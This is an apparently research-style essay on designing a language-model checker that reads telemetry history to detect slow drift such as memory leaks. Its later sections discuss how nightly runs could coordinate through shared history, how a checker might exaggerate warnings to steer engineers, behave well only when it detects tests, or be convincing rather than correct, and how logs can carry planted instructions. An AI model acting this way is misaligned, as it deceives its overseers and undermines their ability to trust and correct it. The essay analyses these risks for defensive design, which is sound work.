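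Comparing two moving averages works better, but it can miss a slow decline. *MOSS* compares the average score of the last 7 days with that of the last 30 and warns when the recent average is at least one point lower. In a steady decline, the 7-day average is about 3.5 days behind the present and the 30-day average about 15, so the gap equals about 11.5 days of decline. If a score fell by 0.08 points a day, the gap would never reach one point. After 50 days the score would have fallen 4 points, twice the gap that *MOSS* counts as critical, although a separate check on the share of bad results might catch the problem.

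A fixed baseline avoids this but goes out of date when the company changes the system. A versioned baseline is a compromise in which the company sets a new reference level for each approved version and keeps the old ones. In *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions*, Daly, Brown and colleagues (2020) describe a similar approach at the database company MongoDB. Its engineers compared each performance test result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release, partly to catch small changes that added up to a downward drift.

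MongoDB's earlier system used a default limit of 10 percent, and by one measure up to 99 percent of its alerts were false. MongoDB replaced it with a program that searches the whole history of each test for change points and calculates separate averages for the stable stretches between them. A person then reviews each change. This greatly reduced false alarms, but the program usually takes three to five days to find a change, and a change point may move or disappear as new results come in.

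Every approved change to a system therefore requires a decision about the baseline. Suppose the developers predicted that the shop's new order program would use 60 percent of memory instead of 50, but it averages 63. If the company sets a new baseline from the latest readings, it accepts 3 extra points that nobody has explained. It is better to raise the baseline by the predicted 10 points, which leaves the other 3 visible as a deviation.

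Repeated resets can hide a long decline even if each reset seems reasonable. Suppose the shop releases a new version every two weeks, each version makes the checkout page 3 percent slower, and the checker compares each version only with the previous one. If the limit is 10 percent, every release passes, and after a year the page takes more than twice as long to load. If the checker also compared each version with the original, it would raise an alarm at the fourth release, when the page was 12.6 percent slower.

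Large companies face slowdowns this small. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports about 800 a year on one of Meta's computing platforms. The median one raises processor use by 0.048 percent. Few people would block a release over that, but 800 increases of that size would add up to about 38 percent.

### Who chooses how far back to look

A checker that requests only the last day of data leaves the rest of the stored history unused. Ordinary technical limits encourage this. The CloudWatch interface described in *GetMetricStatistics* returns at most 1,440 data points per request, which covers one day of one-minute readings or 60 days of hourly ones, but the checker has to ask for the hourly ones. If it requests one-minute data from three weeks ago, it gets nothing back, and a badly designed checker might treat the empty result as a quiet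 period.

Some AI systems have chosen badly when left to decide which times and baselines to use. Maddi, Naval and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel*, tested four data-analysis agents on artificial business and network data. The agents correctly answered 73 percent of questions where the order of events didn't matter, but only 10 percent of questions about specific incidents. They tended to assume when an incident had happened instead of finding the time in the data, and they compared readings with baselines that didn't come from the data. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4.1, so current ones may do much better.

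Newer evidence supports giving models more freedom. Bi and colleagues compared simple set-ups, two of which let the model choose its own queries, with five published agents whose programs fixed part of the investigation. On 90 computer failures, the simple set-ups named the right cause first in 65 to 77 percent of cases, against 16 to 53 percent for the published agents. In the inventory case, one agent followed a fixed procedure and never read the logs containing the decisive error messages.

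However, this experiment didn't test whether a model looks far enough back. Every system received the period of the failure and an earlier period for comparison. Bi and colleagues rejected 69 candidate cases because the earlier period wasn't clean, a test that a slow leak would often fail. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) used another set of failures, in which every system receives the correct 30-minute window. Their system also set its alarm thresholds from the same day's data. The shop's leak moves by half a point in a day, so thresholds set this way would move with it.

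A query fixed by the designers ensures that the checker gets enough history, but it can't adapt. A 60-day query will miss most of a two-year decline, and it may return nothing after someone renames the metric. The designers can combine the two approaches by starting every run with a fixed long-range query and letting the model request more data. The fixed query adds little to the model's input, since 60 nightly readings are only 60 numbers.

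### The minimum record

To detect slow drift, a checker needs four things besides recent readings:

- A reference period from a time when someone confirmed that the system was healthy. It should be long enough to include the regular cycles, and the normal deletion rules shouldn't apply to it. If the company can't keep the readings themselves, it should at least keep their number, average and standard deviation.
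- The change log, with the date of each update and restart and its expected effect on each metric. Restarting a program frees the memory that it has leaked, so without these dates one leak can look like several unrelated climbs. The log should also list every baseline reset with the old and new values, so that a checker can add them up.
- The definition of each metric, including its unit, what it counts, how often the software measures it and any earlier names. If a language model produces the metric, the definition should include the model's version.
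- A count of expected and received readings. One reading a minute should produce 1,440 a day. If only 1,380 arrive and the missing hour is always the busiest one, the checker should report that it can't judge the trend, even if all the readings it has look normal.

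## Raw history or computed change statistics as the checker's input

Once the store holds this record, the designers must decide how much of it to give the language model and in what form. They can copy the readings into the model's input, draw them as a chart, have an ordinary program calculate a CUSUM and pass on the result, or let the model request calculations itself. The choice affects the cost of each run, the chance of finding a slow leak and the amount of outside text that reaches the model.

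### Four ways to present sixty days

| Input | What goes in | What the model does | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Readings and log lines, as text | Finds the pattern and judges it | High, and grows with every reading | Faint trends among many numbers |
| Plot | An image of the series | Judges the shape | Low for each chart | Changes too small to draw, or too many lines |
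| Computed statistics | A few results from a fixed program | Interprets them | Very low | Changes that nobody thought to test for |
| Tools | A question, then the results of each calculation | Chooses calculations and interprets them | Depends on the number of rounds | The wrong calculation, or too much trust in the right one |

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its operator usually pays by the token. The shop's sixty nightly readings cost almost nothing, but readings taken every minute over the same sixty days come to 86,400 numbers, or roughly 350,000 tokens if each number takes four. A memoryless checker has to reread them all every night.

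A plot is a much smaller input, but it loses detail. In a chart 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, each column of pixels represents 86 of those readings, and one percentage point of memory is five pixels tall. The shop's leak would climb 150 pixels in sixty days, which is easy to see despite the nightly scatter. A rise of 0.005 percentage points, which can matter to a company with millions of servers, would be a fortieth of a pixel.

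An ordinary program can test all 86,400 readings and give the model one line of results, which the model then only has to interpret. If the model uses tools instead, it also has to decide what to calculate. *HYVE* (2026) describes a way of preparing machine data for language models that includes a function called DETECT_ANOMALY. The model names a table and a column, and the function returns a short report on any unusual value instead of the whole series. This is safer than cutting a long series to fit the model's input, which can remove the few readings that matter.

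However, the sample version of this function flags only values several standard deviations from normal. If it calculated "normal" from all the shop's sixty nights, the leak would raise the average to about 65 percent and the standard deviation to about 13 points. The expected reading on the last night, 80 percent, would be only 1.1 standard deviations above the average, so a limit of three would miss it.

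### How well models read a series

Early results were discouraging. Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, gave artificial series to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2-Llama3-76B and asked them where the abnormal stretches began and ended. The models generally did better with plots than with numbers. Shortening a series from 1,000 readings to 300 improved their answers even though it discarded information, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made them worse. Zhou and Yu concluded that the models could find trivial anomalies but saw no evidence that they understood subtle ones in real data.

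One of their results is more hopeful for slow drift. The models did about as well on slope changes too small for a person to see on a chart as on obvious ones. But only part of each series was abnormal, so the models could compare that part with normal behaviour. If a leak began before the first stored reading, the series contains no normal behaviour for comparison.

The finding about reasoning already looks out of date. In *MMTS-BENCH*, Yin, Liu and Nan (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning and combining text with images each substantially improved performance. General-purpose models also did much better across different subjects than models adapted for time series. They were weaker on local details than on the series as a whole, but the whole series matters more for detecting slow drift.

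Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, compared the inputs directly. They put multiple-choice questions to two open models, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b. In one set-up the model saw the numbers in its prompt, in another it could examine the data only by writing Python code, and in a third it could do both. The questions came from two collections, TimeSeriesExam and TSFU. The percentages of correct answers were:

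| Model and questions | Numbers only | Code only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 65.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 40.1 |
| qwen3-next-80b, TimeSeriesExam | 63.5 | 56.4 | 68.1 | 40.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 55.6 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 29.3 |

Models with code did better on trends and on questions that called for a statistical test. When asked whether a series kept the same statistical behaviour over time, they got 46 percent right, against 28 percent for models with only the numbers. But models with only the numbers did better on abrupt changes, by 52 percent to 44. With only the numbers, gpt-oss-120b used 3.3 times as many tokens on TimeSeriesExam as it did with code, and it ran out of its token allowance on 27 percent of the questions.

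The two kinds of input led to different mistakes. According to an automated judge, whose labels agreed with human ones about 90 percent of the time, models with only the numbers chose an unsuitable approach in a third of their answers. Models with only code did so in a tenth of their answers, but in about a quarter they chose the right approach and then used the wrong method or threshold. In one case the model's code kept failing with syntax errors, and the model guessed that two series were positively correlated. A fixed tool that engineers have tested would at least prevent that sort of failure.

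TimeSeriesExam uses artificial series. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also generated questions from real healthcare, finance and weather data, and found that performance was limited there too. For computer systems, the closest test is *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which has 750 questions about telemetry from 63 real incidents at the monitoring company Datadog. The best existing model, GPT-5, got 62.7 percent right. Human experts made different mistakes from the models, so a perfect judge choosing between an expert's answer and a model's would have reached 87.2 percent.

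Some of the Datadog series contained so many parallel lines that they overloaded both charts and text inputs. Splitting up such a series can hide an anomaly. In one example, the average lifetime of security certificates on one group of servers looked abnormal only when compared with the other groups.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the readings. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested four specialised systems by changing the readings but not the questions. One change was to shuffle the readings, which matters here because a slow leak shows up only in their order. After the shuffle, one system, ChatTS, correctly distinguished normal series from anomalous ones 69 percent of the time, up from 62. On pattern-recognition questions, it scored about 59 percent without a series and 60 percent with one.

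ChatTS still changed about 30 percent of its pattern answers when the series was removed, so the readings did affect its answers, but they barely improved its accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found that the systems' written explanations often described features that weren't in the data. So if a checker writes that memory use "has risen steadily since Tuesday", the operator should want to see the numbers.

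Further training helps unevenly. In *TimeThink* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a specialised model's score on questions about matching shifts in average level from 0.39 to 0.76, but its score on questions about trend reversals fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do considerably better, so the scores are more useful for comparing inputs than for estimating how often a current checker would miss a leak. The comparison may also change, because code helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt qwen3-next-80b, which was worse at writing it. The case for giving models tools should get stronger as they get better at programming.

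### When the history gets longer

The rising-line test gave a far stronger signal with sixty nights of readings than with fifteen. Language models don't reliably benefit from a longer history. *TemporalBench* (2026) gave two agents and a plain language model histories of different lengths, and their results did not steadily improve as the history grew. One agent often did best on the first group of tasks with less than the full history. The recommended remedy is to select the relevant stretches and summarise the rest.

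*TS-Haystack* (2026) used recordings from 100 seconds to 24 hours long. On recordings longer than an hour, language models adapted for time series scored close to zero on tasks such as locating an event. A language model that called separate classifiers to examine parts of the recording did better. When the researchers instead supplied the correct labels and times as text, accuracy was above 90 percent. This suggests the models could reason about events well enough but had trouble extracting them from the signal.

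A long input may also reduce accuracy by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. The paper proposes having the model write out the relevant evidence before it answers. The experiments didn't use time series, but a checker with months of logs in its input might well have the same problem.

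### Detectors that find changes and models that explain them

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by using statistical programs to find changes and a language model to explain them. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Ten detection programs examine the same series. The system groups the dates they report and accepts a change if enough programs agree, for example five. The language model then suggests a cause based on the change's date, size and direction, a confidence score, and summary statistics from before and after the change.

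The test used seven public series, each with one known change, such as the fall in British road casualties after the seatbelt law of 1983. The system found six of the changes and raised four false alarms. A version that picked a single detection method for each series found three and raised one false alarm. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1) then explained the six changes, and 10 of their 18 explanations were right.

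Seven series is a very small sample, and such well-documented changes are easier to explain than a leak in one shop's software. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added a search of private documents. In a test with an invented company's 31 documents, the system found the one memo that explained a jump in users. Without that memo, it reported that the documents didn't explain the change. In the shop, the change log would serve the same purpose as the memo. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that their confidence scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so a checker shouldn't treat 0.9 as a 90 percent chance.

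The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) contains a sample prompt for a similar arrangement. The prompt tells the model to keep the detector's evidence separate from evidence in logs and other text, and not to overrule the detector when the other evidence is weak. The model can answer "normal", "anomalous" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" suits a checker with gaps in its data.

*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) gives the language model more influence. A forecasting model predicts the next readings in a continuous stream and flags any that fall well outside its prediction. Gemini 1.5 Flash then examines the readings on either side of the flagged one, waiting for later readings if necessary, and decides whether it was a one-off event or part of a lasting change. The system replaces one-off readings with the forecast, but keeps those that seem part of a lasting change and retrains the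 forecasting model on them.

They trained on the first 80 percent of each series and tested on the rest. They scored how well the detector separated normal from abnormal readings, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The score rose on most series, with the largest gain from 0.50 to 0.85, but in the worst case it fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The paper gives the number of series as 33 in one place and 45 in another. They compared the retrained detector only with the original, so it is unclear how much the language model's decisions contributed.

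CALM would be a poor choice for finding the shop's leak. In its main example, a server's processor use jumps from about 30 percent to 60 and stays there. Gemini correctly classifies this as a lasting change, so the system would retrain the forecasting model to treat 60 percent as normal. But a lasting change may be a fault, and the language model isn't given a change log that could help it tell whether it is. A slow leak might never reach the language model, because the forecasting model can learn to treat a steady climb as normal, as CloudWatch's model can.

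### Finding tiny changes at Meta

Ordinary code can detect very small changes in a series without a language model reading it. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 series and finds increases in processor use as small as 0.005 percent. Increases of 0.005 to 0.01 percent on just one of Meta's platforms would together have wasted about 4,000 servers a year.

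The smallest change FBDetect can detect is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the readings and n is their number. Collecting four times as many readings only halves it, so Meta also reduces the variance by measuring subroutines, the small parts that make up a program. If a subroutine uses 0.1 percent of processor time, an increase of 0.005 percentage points is a 5 percent increase in that subroutine, which is much easier to detect. FBDetect regularly records which subroutines are running. If one appears in 8 of 100 samples, the system estimates that it uses 8 percent of processor time.

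The store has to contain these measurements before any checker runs. The method also works on smaller services. FBDetect can find increases of 0.5 percent on a billing service with 16 servers.

In Meta's systems, typical change-point programs would produce 99.7 percent false positives, because server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic keep causing temporary changes. FBDetect removes regular cycles, checks whether a change goes away by itself and groups alarms that probably have the same cause. Programmers also often move work from one subroutine to another without increasing the total, which explained 34 percent of the apparent increases in subroutines' processor time. FBDetect dismisses such an increase if the surrounding code as a whole uses no more processor time than before.

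FBDetect mainly looks for the effects of changes to code or settings, and it compares recent readings with a moving baseline of 7 to 16 days. This comparison can miss a slow enough climb, just as the two moving averages in *MOSS* can miss a slow decline. The longest comparison, for Meta's advertising servers, compares nine days with the sixteen before them, with a limit of 0.1 percent. A steady rise of 0.007 percentage points a day would never reach that limit but would add about 2.5 points in a year.

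Meta's FBDetect finds thousands of regressions a week and can pass them to an "AI Regression Solver", according to sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect*, a third-party summary of a Meta post from April 2026. Previously, engineers had to resolve the regressions themselves.

### A change in the model itself

The shop's checker probably runs on a model hosted by another company, which can change the model without telling the shop. The same telemetry might then get a different verdict, and an engineer who replays an old run might be testing a different model. The shop can also detect such a change from small stored statistics.

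Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a hosted model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, partly because of other traffic on the same machines, so the researchers average each token's log-probability within each of two sets of replies and take the average absolute difference between the sets. To test whether chance could explain that difference, they repeatedly mix the replies and divide them at random.

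In laboratory tests on small models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The researchers then checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

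They call the changes suspected because they had no independent record to compare them with. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method works only on services that return log-probabilities, which 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter did. It can't show what changed or whether the change matters, and a provider could recognise the test request and answer it with the old model.

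The live monitoring compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, so it could miss a gradual change, just as the shop's seven-night comparison misses the leak. But because the researchers stored the values, anyone who has them can compare this week's with those from months ago. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest using a CUSUM. The shop could store the same few numbers beside each verdict, and an engineer could then check them for signs that the model had changed before replaying a run. Yao Xie adds that reliability guarantees may need rebuilding after monitoring raises an alarm. The shop would do this by testing the checker again on cases with known answers.

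### What each input leaves out

A CUSUM is exact if its readings and settings are right, and it takes almost no computation. Outsiders can choose parts of log lines and so plant instructions in them, but a CUSUM leaves very little room for this because its output is a number such as 5.25.

Raw history can include both readings and logs, which carry different risks. Readings, like computed statistics, are mostly numbers, so they can mislead the model mainly through their values. Logs may contain sentences that an attacker wrote. Designers who want the model to see the original data can therefore give it the readings without the logs, though they have to be careful with the names and labels attached to the readings, because those are text.

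The main weakness of computed statistics is that they show only the changes someone thought to measure. Suppose a fault in the shop's checkout page starts rejecting customers with accented letters in their names, while an unrelated repair reduces payment failures. The total number of errors stays flat and its CUSUM stays near zero. Anyone who read a sample of the error messages would soon notice the problem. A program could also find it by counting each kind of message separately, but someone would first have to decide to count them that way.

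A model that chooses its own calculations can have the same blind spot. Rechtorík and colleagues describe a model that had to say how the period of a repeating wave changed. It could use only code, and it measured the wave by counting sign changes. When the sign changes stopped halfway through, it concluded that the wave had stopped and missed a change in the pattern. Looking at a chart might have prevented this.

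Their results favour giving the model both kinds of input, since the combined set-up had the highest overall score in every comparison. For the shop, a sensible default is to compute statistics for every metric and include a short series of nightly readings for any metric that raises an alarm. The model can request more readings. It should see raw log text only when the numbers point to a particular period or program, or in an occasional separate search for problems that no metric covers. This default will miss some unforeseen faults until the next such search, but reading every log every night would cost far more and expose every run to any text outsiders had written in the logs.

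### A compact record for the shop

Suppose that the shop's leak starts after the night of 30 September, with memory usage at its healthy level of 50 percent, and adds half a percentage point each night. To keep the arithmetic simple, the readings here leave out the nightly scatter, although the CUSUM still measures deviations in units of its standard deviation, 10 points. On the night of 24 October, an ordinary program gives the checker this record:

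| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Metric | Memory used by the order program, in percent, each night at 03:00; definition unchanged since 1 May |
| Reference period | 23 June to 30 September, 100 nights; mean 50, standard deviation 10 |
| Recent level | 60.5, the average of the last seven nights |
| Statistic | Upward CUSUM 5.25; allowance 0.5, limit 5; alarm |
| Estimated change date | 11 October, the first night after the CUSUM was last at zero |
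| Missing readings | 2 of 100 in the reference period, 0 of 24 since |

The model doesn't need arithmetic to detect that memory has risen above its normal level and that missing readings probably aren't the reason. At about 200 tokens each, records for a thousand metrics would take 200,000 tokens, fewer than sixty days of one-minute readings for a single metric.

The estimated date is ten days late because the allowance keeps the CUSUM at zero until the leak has raised memory by more than 5 points. If the model checked only the change log for 11 October, it would find nothing relevant, or it might attribute the leak to a harmless update from that day. The record therefore has to include how the program estimated the date, so that the model can account for the CUSUM's delay in dating gradual changes and look further back.

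It therefore sends a follow-up query with four parts:

- metric: memory used by the order program
- dates: 1 September to 24 October
- calculation: nightly readings, with the best-fitting level stretch followed by a straight line
- other records: change-log entries for the same dates

The model chooses the metric and calculation from fixed lists, so it doesn't need to write code. The program returns 54 readings and reports that the line starts to rise after 30 September, at 0.5 points a day. The change log shows that the shop installed a new version of the order program on 30 September and expected no effect on memory. The checker can now report a probable leak in that version. If daytime traffic still adds 20 points, memory will run out around 29 November, 36 days after the check.

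With real scatter, that date would be much less certain. Even if the checker knew the healthy level and the starting date exactly, a slope estimated from 24 readings would have a standard error of about 0.14 points a day. A slope one standard error steeper or shallower would move the predicted crash to 16 November or 23 December, respectively. The report should give that range. Even the earlier date leaves the shop's engineers more than three weeks to examine the new version.

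## Which safety benefits of boundedness survive when a checker reads history

The shop's checker needed 54 nights of readings and a change log to trace the leak to the update of 30 September, so it no longer started without any history. The fairest way to test the claimed benefits of bounded runs is with the simplest design that includes history, in which the checker can read the record but can't alter it, sends its verdict to an engineer, and then ends.

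### Time limits, resources and actions

The time limit still works, because the program that starts the checker enforces it and nothing in the record can extend it. But ending a run no longer guarantees that the next one will rely only on new evidence. When a checker read only the current night's memory usage, a false alarm caused by random variation did not make another more likely the next night.

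A checker that reads history uses mostly the same evidence every night. On day 23, the rising-line test reuses the 22 readings it used the night before and adds one, so the two results have a correlation of 0.94. If a healthy program sets off the test on day 22, the chance that it does so again on day 23 is about 55 percent. For a checker that compares only the latest reading with a fixed limit, that chance is 0.13 percent. An engineer who treats three alarms in a row as three confirmations counts much of the same evidence three times. The model can also repeat errors of judgement. If on Tuesday it mistakes the climb before Christmas for a leak, it will probably do the same on Wednesday. Ending a run still limits how long that run can cause trouble, but an independent second opinion requires a different test, a different model or a couple more weeks of readings.

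Limits on computing power and money also survive, since processing sixty readings takes almost none of either. Information is also a resource, but the benefit of limiting it weakens. Drexler's ways to constrain an AI system from outside, without understanding its inner workings, include limiting the information that goes in, which he calls "knowledge metering", and restarting the system from a saved state to control what it retains. In an earlier paper, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he explains that tasks can bring in information about the outside world, but it need not build up, because a system that restarts carries nothing forward.

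The shop's checker follows this rule exactly, but information still builds up because the trend store keeps it. Restarting no longer limits how much information a run can get about earlier nights, so the designers have to set that limit in the query. The checker still can't get information that the query leaves out. It can't infer the engineers' names from nightly memory readings alone, just as, in Drexler's example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

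The checker gains one new kind of action, querying the store. The designers should enforce read-only access through a database account without write permission, since a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Reading can still do damage, because two years of readings taken every second come to 63 million numbers for one metric, and a request for all of them could slow down a database that the shop's other monitoring needs. A cap on the size and duration of each query would prevent this. Many databases also log the queries they receive, so even a read-only checker leaves records, though these matter only if a later run can read them.

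### Three things called memory

Whether a plan can carry over from one run to the next depends on what sort of memory the record supplies. The word covers at least three things:

| Kind of memory | Example | Does finding a slow leak require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The world's past | Memory usage was 52 percent on 4 October | Yes |
| The checker's own past | On 4 October the checker passed the program and judged the rise harmless | No |
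| A stored plan | Say nothing until usage reaches 70 percent, then ask for permission to restart programs | No |

A definition from robotics shows why the world's past is necessary. *HeLM* (2026) describes a memory system for robots that receive one instruction after another. It defines inter-episode tasks as those where a later instruction requires information from an earlier episode that the robot can't recover from what it observes now. In symbols,

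P(s_t | observations since this episode began) ≠ P(s_t | all observations since the start)

where s_t is the present state of the world (the full version also includes the instructions). The shop's leak fits this definition while the checker sees only tonight's reading. A reading of 65 percent suggests a fault if usage was 50 percent a month ago, and nothing unusual if it has been 65 percent all year.

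The robot solves the problem by keeping a summary of earlier episodes in its own memory, whereas the shop's checker can query the trend store.

Much research on memory for AI agents concerns the second kind, the agent's own past. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark, uses the term cross-episode memory for information summarised from an agent's previous attempts at tasks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines episodic memory as the lasting storage of an agent's experiences across sessions, and lists regulating its influence on reasoning as an open problem. Such memory could help a checker, for example by showing that its last five warnings about the backup program were false. But a CUSUM or a rising-line test uses no past verdicts, so a checker can detect drift without them.

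Records of the world and records of the checker's own verdicts overlap when someone acts on a verdict. If an engineer restarts a program because the checker gave a warning, the restart is an event in the world, and later runs need its date to interpret the readings. The designers can still leave the warning out of the history those runs receive.

Stored numbers can also carry past goals into later runs. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) defines a "goal-memoryless" agent as one that acts on its current goal and doesn't use past goals as data about how the world behaves. UCBVI, an established learning algorithm, doesn't meet this definition because it caps its new value estimates at those from the previous episode, which it calculated for an earlier goal. A trend store of plain readings avoids this problem, but a stored "risk score" reflects the question it was designed to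 answer, so it may carry old priorities into a later run with a different question.

### Plans that nobody stores

The checker can't write to the record, so it can't leave a plan there. Drexler observes that representing a plan takes information, so removing information irrelevant to the task tends to remove plans. Sixty memory readings from ordinary monitoring software have no obvious place for a plan. This benefit therefore survives in the literal sense.

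However, a plan need not be stored if the same model runs every night and its trained tendencies would lead it to the same plan each time. In a 2025 essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler argues that drives such as self-preservation don't arise in AI systems by default, because developers select models for useful performance and not for their own survival. But he also warns that language models learn patterns of human goal-directed behaviour from their training text, including the pursuit of power, and that the right context can activate these patterns.

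Access to history gives separate runs a way to coordinate. A model that reads the change log can follow a rule such as "exaggerate on the third night after a restart" without any message from an earlier run. A model that sees only tonight's reading can't, because it doesn't know when the last restart was. There is no evidence that current checkers do this, but keeping each run's memory blank no longer rules it out.

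Drexler lists several conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of actors, similarity between them (such as shared histories), and repeated decisions in which everyone can observe what the others do. Nightly runs of one model on one record are very similar, and reading the record gives them a shared history. But if the record leaves out their verdicts, the runs still can't directly observe one another's decisions, so some protection against collusion remains.

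Drexler's main remedy is to use diverse systems, with some proposing answers and others criticising them. The shop could give the same record to a model from another company and ask it to find errors in the verdict. At about 200 tokens per metric, a second reading would add little to the cost. Models trained on much the same text may still share some faults, so the second model would make collusion harder but not impossible.

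### Long memory with a short goal

A mathematical result shows that a system can learn from its whole history and still pursue a goal that ends with the current episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical reinforcement learner, meaning a system that chooses actions to earn numerical rewards.

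BoMAI's life consists of episodes, each with m steps. It considers a huge set of possible models of the world. Before each episode it uses everything that it observed in all earlier episodes to find the most probable one. It then chooses its actions at step j of episode i to maximise

E[ r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1) | everything observed so far ]

where r stands for a reward and E for the average that the chosen model predicts. The information to the right of the bar goes back to the first episode, while the sum of rewards stops at the end of the current one. BoMAI is therefore far from memoryless, but it gains nothing from rewards in later episodes.

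A short-term goal alone wouldn't make BoMAI safe, because it might still gain power over the outside world quickly enough to increase its rewards within the episode. So BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any unused steps earn zero reward. By the time BoMAI's actions can affect anything outside, its rewards are final, so gaining power there can't increase them.

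Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might conclude that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator types. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well. If BoMAI held the mistaken belief, it would expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

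BoMAI addresses this by favouring models of the world that need little working memory during an episode. It multiplies the starting probability of a model that needs ℓ cells of memory by β^ℓ, where β is less than 1. Keeping track of the room should take less memory than keeping track of the room and everything outside it, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

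Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on "benign" models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. In a benign model, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

The proofs assume that the candidates BoMAI considers include the true model of the world and a true description of how the mentor behaves. They also assume that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that no information leaves the room while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues offer modest evidence for the memory assumption. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size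 of the simulated environment.

BoMAI is also impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Its safety result holds only in the limit, after an unknown number of episodes. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about the episodes before then. The result therefore gives the shop no guarantee about its checker, but it does refute the general claim that a system that learns from a long past must have long-term goals.

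### Judging a drift warning on the night

BoMAI's design depends on the rewards being final before the door opens, which is harder to arrange for a checker that looks for slow drift. On 24 October, the shop's checker predicted a crash around 29 November. If the company judges that prediction by whether the shop crashes, the success test extends five weeks past the end of the run.

If the company trained its model on such results, training would reward anything that kept the shop from crashing, including exaggerated warnings that frightened the engineers into restarting every program weekly. The checker would learn to influence what people do after it ends, and its success would no longer be local.

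The company can avoid this by training and testing the checker on old records in which engineers already know whether there was a leak. Each answer can then be scored as soon as the run ends. In live use, the company should ask the checker whether the recorded readings up to tonight show a rise that the change log doesn't explain. This arrangement preserves the local success test, although the evidence now covers two months instead of one night. The designers could also deduct points for unnecessary queries. This follows Drexler's argument that strong optimisation can reduce risk when the objective is limited in space, time and scope and the scoring penalises resource use and side effects.

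Like the translation system in Drexler's example, a checker can use broad knowledge for a narrow task, turning a long record into a short verdict. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this, and warns that using similar knowledge for unlimited profit-making by autonomous companies could be extremely dangerous. The shop's telemetry is likewise much safer in a system that checks for memory leaks than in one designed to keep revenue growing.

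Even a well-scored checker may learn to be convincing rather than correct. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for BoMAI, whose operator can reward correct answers only as far as he or she can recognise them. They don't consider such deception dangerous, because an unambitious system gives people time to find its mistakes and try again. Operators might hear a proposal in one episode and ask for the best argument against it in the next. The shop can do the same by using a separate run to argue against each warning. But not all of the checker's mistakes are as harmless, since a missed leak can still crash the shop.

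### What a long history gives away

A checker that reads a long history can learn about people as well as programs. From three months of alarms and replies, it might learn that nobody responds between two and six on Sunday mornings, which engineers approve changes without looking at them, or that artificial test faults always appear on the first Monday of the month. It could learn none of this from one night's memory reading. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only then.

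Drexler admits that such knowledge is hard to limit. He writes that when a system receives samples of everyday information about the world, the extent of what it can infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Removing the staff rota might not hide when someone was working, because restart times also show this.

A checker that can only send a report and end can do little with this knowledge, but it could do more if the company later allows it to restart programs. It is therefore better to leave out information that drift detection doesn't need. The change log needs the date of each update and its expected effect, but not the name of the person who approved it or how long the approval took. A checker looking for a memory leak doesn't need a record of who answered which alarm. Engineers can also insert test faults into copies of real histories on random dates, so that the checker can't identify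 the tests by their dates.

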